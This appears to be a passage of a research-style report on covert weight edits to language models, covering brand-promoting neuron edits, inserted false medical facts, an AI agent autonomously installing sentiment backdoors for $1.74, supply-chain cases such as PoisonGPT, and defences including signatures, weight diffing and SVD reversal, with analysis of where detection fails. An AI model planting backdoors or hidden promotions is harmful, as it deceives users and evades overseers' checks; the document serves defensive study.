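Getting a model to name a brand is the easiest form of advertising to build in. Yun and colleagues found that amplifying a brand's neurons makes the model name it more often. An edit saved in the weights of those neurons would probably work too, as long as the model already associates the brand with the subject.

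A small rise in a well-known brand's score may be enough to rank it first. In the earlier pizza prompt, "beer" had a probability of 30 per cent and "cola" 20. Raising cola's score by 0.41 points makes the two equally likely. If the program always picks the most likely token, any further rise makes it choose cola every time. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, cola needs a rise of about 1.4 points to be picked in half of the answers. An obscure brand with a probability of 0.01 per cent would need 8 points to match beer, and an edit that strong is much more likely to make the model repeat the name or promote it in the wrong places.

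In the Red Cross example, amplifying 700 neurons made the charity appear earlier in the answer, but the study doesn't report how often a brand came first. Longer answers are harder because the edit has to put the brand first in a list without repeating it in second and third place. Models normally don't repeat list items, so the edit has to be weak enough to preserve that behaviour.

Persuasion is a different kind of task because a good argument has to suit what the user asked, stay consistent over hundreds of tokens and deal with objections. A small edit contains too little information to supply all this, so it would have to use abilities the model already has. Part of this may happen without further editing, since a model that has just written a brand's name tends to continue with text that fits it, such as reasons for the recommendation. The 200-neuron version of the Red Cross answer contained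 more detail about the charity, but that doesn't necessarily make it more convincing, and the study didn't test whether anyone would have donated.

There is good evidence that language models can persuade people when told to. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI was as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour. A later analysis of eight studies found no significant difference between language models and humans. These comparisons don't show that a small edit could make a model as persuasive about one product.

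| Goal of the edit | Well-known brand | Unknown brand |
|---|---|---|
| Name the brand when the subject comes up | Plausible with a small edit | Difficult, because the link has to be new |
| Rank it first | Plausible, but with little direct evidence | Unlikely without side effects |
| Argue for it persuasively | Possible if the edit triggers an existing ability; untested | Unlikely, because the model knows no reasons to give |

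### Whether users would notice

If a model recommends a famous cola with pizza, a customer who asks only once can't tell whether it was edited to do so. Even if the edit raises cola from 20 to 50 per cent of answers, the original model could have given the same answer. People would most easily notice a clumsy promotion that makes the model repeat a name or bring it up in unrelated conversations, as Golden Gate Claude did.

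People can also suspect advertising where there may be none. Schneier on Security reports widespread speculation among users that ChatGPT's answers contained paid placements, when OpenAI had only just announced that it would start testing advertisements. Such suspicion is a poor guide to whether a model is promoting something, but it suggests that trust can suffer before any advertising begins. The persuasion trials compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how the effects of hidden advertisements differ from those of labelled ones. To measure the harm of a covert advertisement, an experiment would have to give people the same recommendation with a label, without one, and with the label revealed only after they had chosen.

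### Labelled advertisements in current chatbots

Some chatbots now carry advertising openly. Schneier on Security listed several services that had introduced it by January 2026, and the newsletter Brain Beats described the situation a few months later. The table combines their accounts.

| Service | Advertising by spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI announced a test in the free version on 16 January; early advertisers included Best Buy, Expedia and Ford |
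| Microsoft Copilot | Had introduced advertisements |
| Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus | Showed them increasingly often |
| Perplexity | Launched them in November 2024 and dropped them in February 2026 |
| Gemini and Claude | None |

According to Brain Beats, subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans see no advertisements, and OpenAI says advertisements do not influence the model's answers. Perplexity stopped using advertisements because it decided they were incompatible with users' trust. One of its executives said a user has to believe "this is the best possible answer".

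A weight edit would break the separation between advertisements and answers that OpenAI promises. A reader who sees a labelled advertisement next to an answer can discount it and still rely on the answer. When the promotion is in the weights, the recommendation itself is the advertisement, so the reader can't discount one and keep the other. Schneier and Sanders give the example of an assistant that recommends an airline or hotel chain to a traveller who can't tell whether the company pays for every mention. They propose that governments require disclosure of paid endorsements. A platform that used neuron auctions could comply by adding a label, because it would know which answers it had altered, but a business that didn't know its model had been edited could not.

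Weight edits are also poorly suited to an honest advertising business, because advertisers expect to choose their audience, change their message and stop when the budget runs out. The amplification that Yun and colleagues propose can change with every question, but a stored edit gives every user the same promotion until somebody replaces the file. Such an edit would appeal more to someone who doesn't run the chatbot and has no other way to influence its answers, such as a person who uploads an altered copy of an open-weight model for others to download. The reported cases of tampered models that promote gambling sites fit this description better than the business of a large AI company.

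## Evidence on hostile edits to models in use

Researchers have repeatedly shown in the laboratory that hostile weight edits can work, but there is very little evidence that anyone has used one against the public. The claim that tampered models promote gambling sites comes from one sentence in a 2025 paper, and no other source seems to confirm it.

### False medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used an existing fact-editing method to insert 1,025 false medical facts into four open models, each with 6 to 8 billion weights. One model, Meditron, specialised in medicine. An edited model might complete "Insulin is a common medication that treats" with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar), which insulin would make worse. The edits changed about 1.1 per cent of a model's weights. They made the false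 answers more likely and the correct ones less likely, including when the researchers reworded the prompts. The models' perplexity on general text stayed the same.

A second test used false statements based on 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. This result is weaker than the first, because the edited Llama 3 8B gave a different answer from the original in only 36.0 per cent of cases, and a different answer isn't necessarily the one an attacker wanted.

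Han and colleagues also tested whether the false facts persist through a conversation. They asked about a fact at the start, moved on to unrelated questions, and found that the model still gave the false answer at the end. But a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so this is weak evidence of how long an edit would last in practice. The researchers also expect the false facts to survive fine-tuning, which is a much harder test.

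Hostile edits can also have broader effects. With the same method, Han and colleagues raised Llama 3's compliance with harmful requests on a standard test from 2 to 58 per cent. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results from other teams. In one experiment, editing a single gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased its bias in most other categories, such as race and religion. An attacker who wanted only one false answer might not want these side effects, since they make the tampering easier to notice.

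These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and Han and colleagues caution that their results might not apply to larger ones.

### Backdoors written by an AI agent

In November 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether an AI agent could plan and carry out a hostile edit by itself (*Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, 2026). They asked an agent running on an inexpensive DeepSeek model to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The agents described earlier made benign changes, such as repairing a model that repeated itself. For the backdoor, the researchers gave the agent a written description of the behaviour, several hundred labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting and testing a copy of the target model.

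The backdoor's intended behaviour was harmless. The target models classified film and business reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor had to make them call positive reviews negative when the trigger was present. The researchers ran 18 sessions on three open models with 0.8 billion to 3 billion weights.

| Measure | Average over 18 sessions |
|---|---|
| Positive reviews called negative when the trigger was present | 99.2% |
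| The same, on the kind of review the agent hadn't worked with | 97.6% |
| Change in accuracy on reviews without the trigger | +0.3 points |
| Change in score on seven multiple-choice tests | +0.07 points |
| Change in score on school mathematics | −0.9 or −1.7 points, depending on the marking |
| Time | 16.5 minutes |
| Cost of using the agent | $1.74 |

On average, the edits left general abilities within 1.7 points of the original models' scores, but results were worse in some sessions. The smallest model lost about 2.5 points in mathematics on average, and 6.25 in one session. On the unfamiliar kind of review, the backdoor worked 75.6 to 100 per cent of the time.

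The agent also needed several attempts to make most of its edits precise. Its first versions typically reacted to inputs that only resembled the trigger, adding 25 to 55 percentage points of error in the worst case. After testing and revision, the added error fell to less than 4 points on average. It was higher, about 10 points, when an agent had worked only with business reviews and the researchers tested the edit on film reviews, which are longer and more varied.

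Most of the edits changed millions of weights, but in one session the agent changed only 6,144, all in one neuron and making up 0.0005 per cent of the model. This backdoor worked on at least 99.8 per cent of positive reviews of both kinds and almost never reacted to similar inputs. A hostile edit can therefore be very small and very selective, although one success in 18 sessions doesn't show how often an agent could repeat it.

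Hostile edits were already quick to make in 2024, when a backdoor method called BadEdit needed 15 poisoned examples and two minutes of computing, according to Youssef and colleagues. The main change since then is that the person ordering the edit no longer has to decide where and how to make it. The Tsinghua team didn't run older methods on the same tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the agent's edits were better than a specialist's.

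### What the laboratory tests leave out

The 99.2 per cent figure comes from a lenient test. The researchers compared only the probabilities of two words, "Positive" and "Negative", after a fixed prompt with two worked examples. Inserting an advertisement would require steering a free-form answer, and the Tsinghua results don't show that an agent could do this as reliably.

Companies often fine-tune a model before using it, but the Tsinghua team tested the edited models without further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) examined how later training affects edited facts in 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods. The table shows what percentage of 1,000 edited facts the models still gave. Light fine-tuning here means LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

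| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After light fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning erased most of the edits in Llama 2 but hardly any in GPT-J. A company therefore couldn't rely on fine-tuning to remove an edit, though an attacker couldn't be sure the edit would survive it either. Edited facts seem easier to erase than facts learned in the original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that several kinds of fine-tuning made GPT-2 XL lose edited facts, while its recall of facts from its original training stayed at about 80 per cent.

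Backdoors may last longer than edited facts. According to Youssef and colleagues, backdoors installed with BadEdit survived fine-tuning. This is plausible because ordinary training text rarely contains the trigger, so training is unlikely to change the model's response to it. A false belief about insulin is more likely to be corrected, since a hospital might well fine-tune the model on medical text that contradicts it.

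The experiments also leave out the checks that a careful business would make. Both teams showed that general tests, such as school mathematics, can miss an edit. But a restaurant would test a chatbot with questions about its own menu, and might notice that the answers kept mentioning the same cola. A business could also compare its copy of the model with the developer's original, a countermeasure discussed in the next section. Neither study involved a working service with staff who read customers' complaints.

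### Reports from outside the laboratory

The best-known tampered model is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security released in 2023 as a demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they edited GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test concerning toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, but an edit about the moon was unlikely to change that score.

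PoisonGPT shows that somebody could publish an edited model on a major site under a misleading name. There is no sign that it deceived anyone. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports just over 40 downloads, and Huynh, Mithril Security's chief executive, thought most came from people who knew about the experiment. The model's page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI, but didn't mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the model after Mithril Security announced what it had done. Mithril Security was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look serious.

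In *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025), Guo, Tang and Huang write that they discovered this kind of attack by observing people in underground markets who distributed compromised models to increase traffic to particular gambling websites. They don't name a market, model or website, and they give no dates, download figures or samples that others could examine. Their only reference for the claim is Huynh and Hardouin's article on PoisonGPT, which doesn't mention gambling.

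The researchers may have seen such models and chosen not to publish details, but nobody else can check the claim. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that anyone used a small edit. Guo and colleagues write that attackers modify a model's weights, but that could also mean fine-tuning, which they used in their own experiments on open models.

Other research on criminal uses of AI describes people misusing models rather than models misleading their users. *Malla* (2024), a study of underground marketplaces, found services based on language models that wrote malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. Buyers of such services know what they are paying for, unlike people using a model that secretly advertises gambling. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) summarises a later investigation by two security firms, SentinelOne and Censys.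 They found criminals using thousands of open models for scams, phishing and disinformation, helped by the removal of safety features.

There is better evidence that criminals can get people to download a fake model. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a Hugging Face page that imitated an official OpenAI release and spread software that steals data from Windows computers. The page recorded about 244,000 downloads before it was removed, though HiddenLayer, the security firm that investigated it, suspects the attackers inflated the number. The attack used ordinary malware, but a similar page could offer an edited model.

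In September 2025, the security company Barracuda wrote in *PoisonGPT* that there had not yet been a confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. This carries some weight because a company that sells protection has little reason to play down a threat. The statement may be out of date, and attacks may have gone unnoticed because a well-made edit would be hard to discover. But the public evidence doesn't support the claim by Guo and colleagues that such attacks are "increasingly prevalent".

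### Who could alter the weights

An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can't edit its weights. The table lists who might be able to make an edit that reaches other people.

| Who | What they could edit | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who redistributes an open-weight model | Their own copy | People who choose that copy over the original |
| A firm that hosts open-weight models | Any model it runs for customers | Customers who don't notice the difference |
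| An employee of a developer | The company's files, if the job gives access to them | A way past internal controls |
| An intruder | Files that the break-in lets them change | A model that loads the changed files |

Redistributing an altered model requires the least access. Youssef and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face don't verify how somebody produced an altered model. A person could share a model they claim to have trained to summarise news, and it could really be better at that while also containing a political edit. Users expect such a model's weights to differ from the original's, so a mismatch wouldn't alarm them.

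Youssef and colleagues also answer the objection that hostile edits matter little because most people use closed models from large companies. They reply that journalists and organisations with strict privacy rules often prefer models they can run themselves, and that readers may then see the output without knowing that a model wrote it. Han and colleagues similarly expect many hospitals to use open models on their own computers to avoid sending patients' data to a private company.

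Closed models are also vulnerable, because some employees can access the weights. An intruder would need to be able to change files, which is harder than copying them if the company keeps its master copies separately. In principle, someone who can induce faults in a computer's memory could also alter a running model's weights, but reloading the original file would undo the change.

People without access to the weights can still try to influence them through the training data. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. This attack works only if the developer trains on the documents, and the attacker can't test the finished model before its release.

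### Whether small edits add a danger of their own

Anyone who can edit a chatbot's weights can usually change its answers in an easier way. A hosting firm, for example, can just change the system prompt. A reseller that passes customers' questions to somebody else's model can add hidden instructions to them without having access to the weights. When Guo and colleagues did this, Google's Gemini 2.5 recommended an invented gambling site as investment advice.

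A redistributor can fine-tune a model but doesn't control the system prompts of the businesses that download it. Guo and colleagues needed one hour on a consumer graphics card to make three open models reproduce almost all of their planted answers. In *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, Schneier (2025) quotes a developer who spent a weekend training an open model to put security holes into some of the code it wrote. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes two simple attacks, one through prompts and one through fine-tuning, that made models recommend ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease.

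Weight edits aren't clearly more effective than prompts either. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making models accept false claims. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for ROME, which edits the weights, and IKE, which puts the claim and some examples into the prompt.

| Model | Method | Gives the false answer | Applies it in multi-step questions | Keeps unrelated answers |
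|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Weight edit | 99.1 | 21.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt | 60.3 | 30.1 | 64.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Weight edit | 87.2 | 24.3 | 50.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | 77.8 | 33.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Weight edit | 99.4 | 18.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 87.0 | 46.5 | 54.7 |

The weight edit was better at producing the false answer itself, but the prompt was better on multi-step questions and changed fewer unrelated answers. Mao and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are more effective overall. Their conclusion depends partly on a third method, WISE, which scored nearly 100 per cent on most of the simpler measures. They group WISE with the prompt-based methods, although it stores new facts in added components.

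Weight edits have the advantage of persisting across services, because an edit is saved in the model file and affects every service that loads it, whereas a system prompt affects only the service that uses it. Fine-tuning has the same advantage, so persistence doesn't make small edits a separate danger when an attacker could do either.

Cost doesn't clearly favour small edits over fine-tuning either. An agent can install a backdoor for $1.74, but an hour of fine-tuning on a consumer graphics card is also cheap. Han and colleagues found that their edits worked better than fine-tuning and did less damage to other answers. However, their comparison favoured editing because they fine-tuned only one layer at a time on the false statements. Someone with more examples and more time could probably get better results from fine-tuning. Small edits do need less data, often a single example, which could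 matter to an attacker who wants to change only one fact.

The best argument for treating small edits as a distinct danger is that they are hard to detect. Staff can read a system prompt that tells a model to favor a certain cola, but nobody can see that preference in a list of weights. Youssef and colleagues argue that edits are also harder to find than ordinary bias, because many detection methods look for patterns across a model's answers, and an edit may affect only one subject. Tests of general knowledge can also miss the damage. Mao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored only about 1 point lower on two such tests after five ROME edits that inserted false facts, even though ROME had changed more than half of the unrelated answers in their other experiment.

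Fine-tuned backdoors can also pass general tests, so a small edit's concealment matters mainly where fine-tuning would be harder to carry out or explain. That might be the case for an employee or intruder with brief access to a company's files. Replacing a whole model with 1.24 billion weights means moving about 2.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the 6,144 new values in the smallest Tsinghua edit take up about 12 kilobytes. The change would stay in place after the person lost access, and colleagues who reviewed the system prompt would find nothing wrong. But a company that routinely verified its weight files could notice a change to even one number.

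A small edit is much less useful to someone who uploads altered models to a public site, because that person has unlimited time with the file and can present any difference from the original as an improvement. If the gambling models exist, their makers had no particular need for a small edit, and ordinary fine-tuning would have been the obvious choice.

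## How well edits can be detected, prevented and reversed

Most defences depend on what the defender can compare the model with. A company that has kept a trusted copy of its model can find any edit to the file within seconds, even a change to one weight, but a customer who can only question a chatbot may never find it.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore detect changes to its weight file by recording the file's hash, recomputing it later and comparing the two. At 1 gigabyte per second, checking the 16-gigabyte file of Llama 3 8B takes 16 seconds.

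Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones shows what has changed, which a mismatch alone does not. After a single-weight edit, the difference is zero everywhere except at one position, which identifies the neuron and the coordinate of the residual stream. Copying the original file back undoes the edit completely.

Someone who downloads a model also needs to know that the recorded hash is genuine, and a digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, users can then verify that nobody tampered with the file on its way to them. Many projects sign software with Sigstore. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes the steps: the publisher logs in to prove its identity, Sigstore issues a one-time certificate, and the event is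 recorded in a public log that only accepts new entries.

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the weights are harmless. The check will still succeed if the publisher or an employee edited the weights before signing. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT under its own name, so a signature would have protected only users who knew to look for EleutherAI's.

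Signatures often cover only a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings files that come with a model. People often change these files after the publisher has signed the weights. Signing the whole package and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on public model sites.

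Publishers are further along in signing models than users are in checking the signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue in a common signature format, but operators who download them still have to set up the check themselves. The closest thing to an automatic check is an add-on in a Red Hat product that verifies a model before a server starts using it.

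### Models that users convert

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantised copy rather than the file its developer signed. Somebody has rounded the copy's weights to about 4 bits each to save memory. The copy has a different hash from the original even if the person who made it was honest. The obvious remedy is to repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same file.

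In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often outsiders could repeat the conversion of a published model. They took the 200 most downloaded collections of converted models on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed. The original weights and other data were available for up to 148 of them, but the file format has no field for the build of the conversion software, and only 19 of the accompanying descriptions included even its release.

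The missing information matters because the same conversion can produce different files on different computers. When Liu and Tsai converted one model into four formats on two common types of processor, the two processors produced different files for three of the formats. The cause was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. Switching this setting off made the files match in all four formats and raised perplexity by 0.06 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

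They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four collections. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one. Once they supplied the compiler setting and the precision used for each matrix, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of processor. Most of these files could therefore have been checked if their makers had disclosed those two details.

A statistical check that tolerates small rounding differences is not a reliable way to detect edits. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, changes of one rounding step to as many as 0.2 per cent of the weights, or about 3 million, could pass as ordinary variation between computers. An edit to a single weight would easily go unnoticed among that many changes. The check also missed a deliberate edit to the table of starting lists.

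Repeating only part of the conversion doesn't help much either. If one of $N$ blocks of weights contains an edit, recomputing $k$ blocks chosen at random has a $k/N$ chance of finding it, so a 95 per cent chance requires recomputing 95 per cent of the model. Recomputing every block still wouldn't reveal an edit made before the conversion.

### Comparing a changed model with its base

Checking a model's hash doesn't help when the model is supposed to differ from the original. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. The hash of such a model would differ from the original's with or without a backdoor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that each party that changes a model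 should sign its own contribution. The signatures would show who made each change, but not what the change does.

Anthropic compares this task to reviewing a software update, where programmers read only the 50 lines that changed out of a million. For a language model, reviewers would look at the weights or neurons that differ from the base model. Syed worked out the formula behind GPT-6 Astra's repair of the small Qwen model by comparing the published weights with the originals.

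In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Researchers had deliberately given each fine-tuned model a known fault. Some had backdoors, some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, and some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had, so existing descriptions of the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

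This is encouraging for auditors looking for a promotional edit, because strengthening a brand's existing neurons also reuses functions the model already has. The comparison would be easiest after a small edit, when there would be only a few neurons to examine. It would be harder if whoever made the edit also fine-tuned the model on harmless text, which changes most of the weights slightly.

Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, reduce the comparison to one number. They fine-tune a model twice, once to show a trait such as "evil" and once to show its opposite, and subtract one set of weights from the other. The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of all weights. If another round of training changes the model by $\Delta$, they measure how closely the two directions agree:

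$$\cos(w, \Delta) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Apart from a few odd cases, this number distinguished training that had caused emergent misalignment from training that hadn't. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves. Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary, and they doubt that a developer could decide what to do from a single, possibly unreliable number. They also expect the method to miss bad behaviour that comes from a model's reasoning while it runs rather than from a change in its character during training.

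This measure would almost certainly miss a single-weight edit. If $\Delta$ is zero except at one weight, the formula gives that weight's share of $w$, which is typically about 1 in 89,000 for a direction spread evenly over 8 billion weights. Rewriting a neuron's whole output vector in the same model could raise this to at most about 1 in 1,400. The measure suits broad changes in character and is likely to miss an edit as narrow as favouring one brand of cola.

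### Finding and reversing an edit without the original

A defender who has only the altered weights can still look for traces of an edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for edits that replace one fact with another. They tried to identify the new answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower, without knowing the subject or the prompt.

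Researchers made 600 edited versions of one of a model's matrices, each containing a different false fact. They put these matrices into the model one at a time, gave it the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained the other weights in the edited layer until the model output the false answer. For methods that edit several layers, they trained the layer just before those. Given an edited matrix, the trained model outputs the false answer that the edit inserted. For kinds of fact that were not in the training set, its accuracy was 87 to nearly 100 per cent on ROME edits.

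To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ give the size of each piece, from largest to smallest. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned in training, so it should be among the largest pieces. Removing the largest few should remove the edit and leave most of the matrix intact. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was nearly identical to the ROME edit, but in Llama 3 8B the edit was spread over several pieces.

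The table shows each method's success rate, in per cent, and how many pieces the researchers removed from each edited matrix to get the best result.

| Editing method and model | Names the new answer | Restores the original answer | Pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 14 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 10 |
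| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2 | 54.9 | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 74.8 | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 | 2,162 |

Results for r-ROME, a variant of ROME, were similar to those for ROME. The new answer could also be read with more than 99 per cent accuracy after edits by MEND, which trains a separate network to write the edits. The reading method failed almost completely on edits by AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit confines an edit to patterns that the model's other knowledge hardly uses, so the new answer stands out less. Reversing AlphaEdit's edits also required removing far more of the matrix. In Llama 3 8B, where a matrix has at most 4,096 pieces, the best result came from discarding more than half of them.

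Removing the false answer was easier than recovering the original one. With 15 pieces removed, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer in 6.5 per cent of cases and its original answer in 80 per cent. After one edit, the model wrote that the American athlete Tim Tebow plays soccer. The original model had continued "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model wrote "for the New York Jets". The repair did no measurable harm on six general tests.

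The researchers trained and tested each reader on edits made by the same method, and they chose the best number of pieces to remove by comparing the results with the original model's answers. A defender without the original model would have to guess both the editing method and the number of pieces. When different numbers of pieces were removed from a matrix, Llama 3 8B gave an average of 1.84 different continuations per passage of ordinary text if the matrix contained an edit, compared with 1.36 if it did not. This difference can help identify suspicious matrices, but it is too small to settle any single case.

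By the same algebra, changing one weight by $d$ adds a rank-one piece of size $|d|$, however many other weights the matrix has. The change of 96 in the earlier toy advertisement might well be among the largest pieces, but a change of 1.5 could be too small to stand out from the ordinary ones. Changing 4,096 weights by about 0.023 each also adds a piece of size 1.5, so this test can't distinguish that edit from a change of 1.5 to a single weight. A list of the largest individual weights might reveal the single-weight edit, though unedited models also have some unusually large weights.

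Backdoors are harder to disable than false facts. Harabor and colleagues tried activation steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A steering direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect such models, worked no better than random directions. No single setting disabled the backdoors across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it.

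### Language models as auditors of raw weights

If AI agents can choose edits, they might also find them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this over three days at the Alan Turing Institute, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They used two small language models, one of which was poisoned and wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave GPT-6 Astra both models' weights as plain text, told it that one model was poisoned and asked it which, without letting it run any code.

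| What Astra had to pick out of a pair | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Add-on weights that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Add-on weights with a backdoor | 30 of 64 |

Guessing would be right half the time and would get at least 7 out of 10 answers right in about one attempt in six, so 7 out of 10 is weak evidence. The result for backdoored add-ons is no better than chance. The 23 correct answers look more convincing, but the researchers had trained only four add-ons and reused them in different arrangements.

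Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. In the ten perfect runs, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained starting lists in one model and untrained ones in the other. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. The clue also depended on the two models being trained separately from the start. Astra did much worse when one model was a slightly altered copy of the other, as it would be after a weight edit.

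*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* helps to explain these limits. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image-recognition networks, also without tools. The model was good at local arithmetic and worked out, for example, that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But it relied on familiar examples to guess what the networks represented. When shown a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, it concluded that the images were animal photos and that the output for trees meant "frog".

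Ahmed's most informative test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of animals and vehicles. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, the model still found the two groups but named the classes in their usual order, so its interpretations of nine pairs were all wrong. Even after Ahmed scrambled the weights, the model guessed CIFAR-10 with 45 per cent confidence and didn't detect the scrambling.

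These results don't refute the replication, because most came from single runs on image classifiers, while the Turing Institute used game-playing networks and small language models. The two studies agree on a good deal. Goworek and colleagues also found that reading a network mostly meant reading its first layer. In Ahmed's tests, the model reported that it had read the outer layers closely and only sampled the middle ones, where most fact edits are. These networks were also tiny, and nobody has shown that an AI model can find a small edit in a model like Llama 3 8B by reading its weights as text. An agent that can run code is more likely to succeed. The largest of the self-editing Qwen models, for example, located its damaged matrix this way.

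### When the defender can only ask questions

Customers of a hosted chatbot can't see its weights, so they have to judge it by its answers. Suppose a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and a tester sends $n$ prompts drawn independently from the same source. The chance of missing the behaviour every time is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and $n$ = 1,000, this is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent.

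| Share of prompts that trigger the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3 million |

These figures assume that the tester recognises the behaviour when it appears, but a recommendation of a well-known cola is easier to miss than a burst of gibberish. The calculation also doesn't help with a secret trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, since $p$ is then practically zero.

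Edits are much easier to detect if testers suspect a particular subject. They can ask the old and new versions of a chatbot the same question about pizza many times and count how often each brand appears. If an edit raised the share of answers mentioning cola from 20 to 50 per cent, about 40 answers from each version would usually be enough to notice. If the service also reports the probability of each token, a single question may be enough. Testers who don't suspect a particular subject might have to compare 1,000 brands, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about 50 of them would appear to have changed by chance. Repeating the test on those 50 would remove most of the false alarms.

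A real difference between versions doesn't prove that anyone edited the weights. The provider may have retrained the model, changed the system prompt or altered how the program picks tokens. Only someone with access to the files can tell which of these happened, so in practice such tests give customers a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

### Protecting a running system

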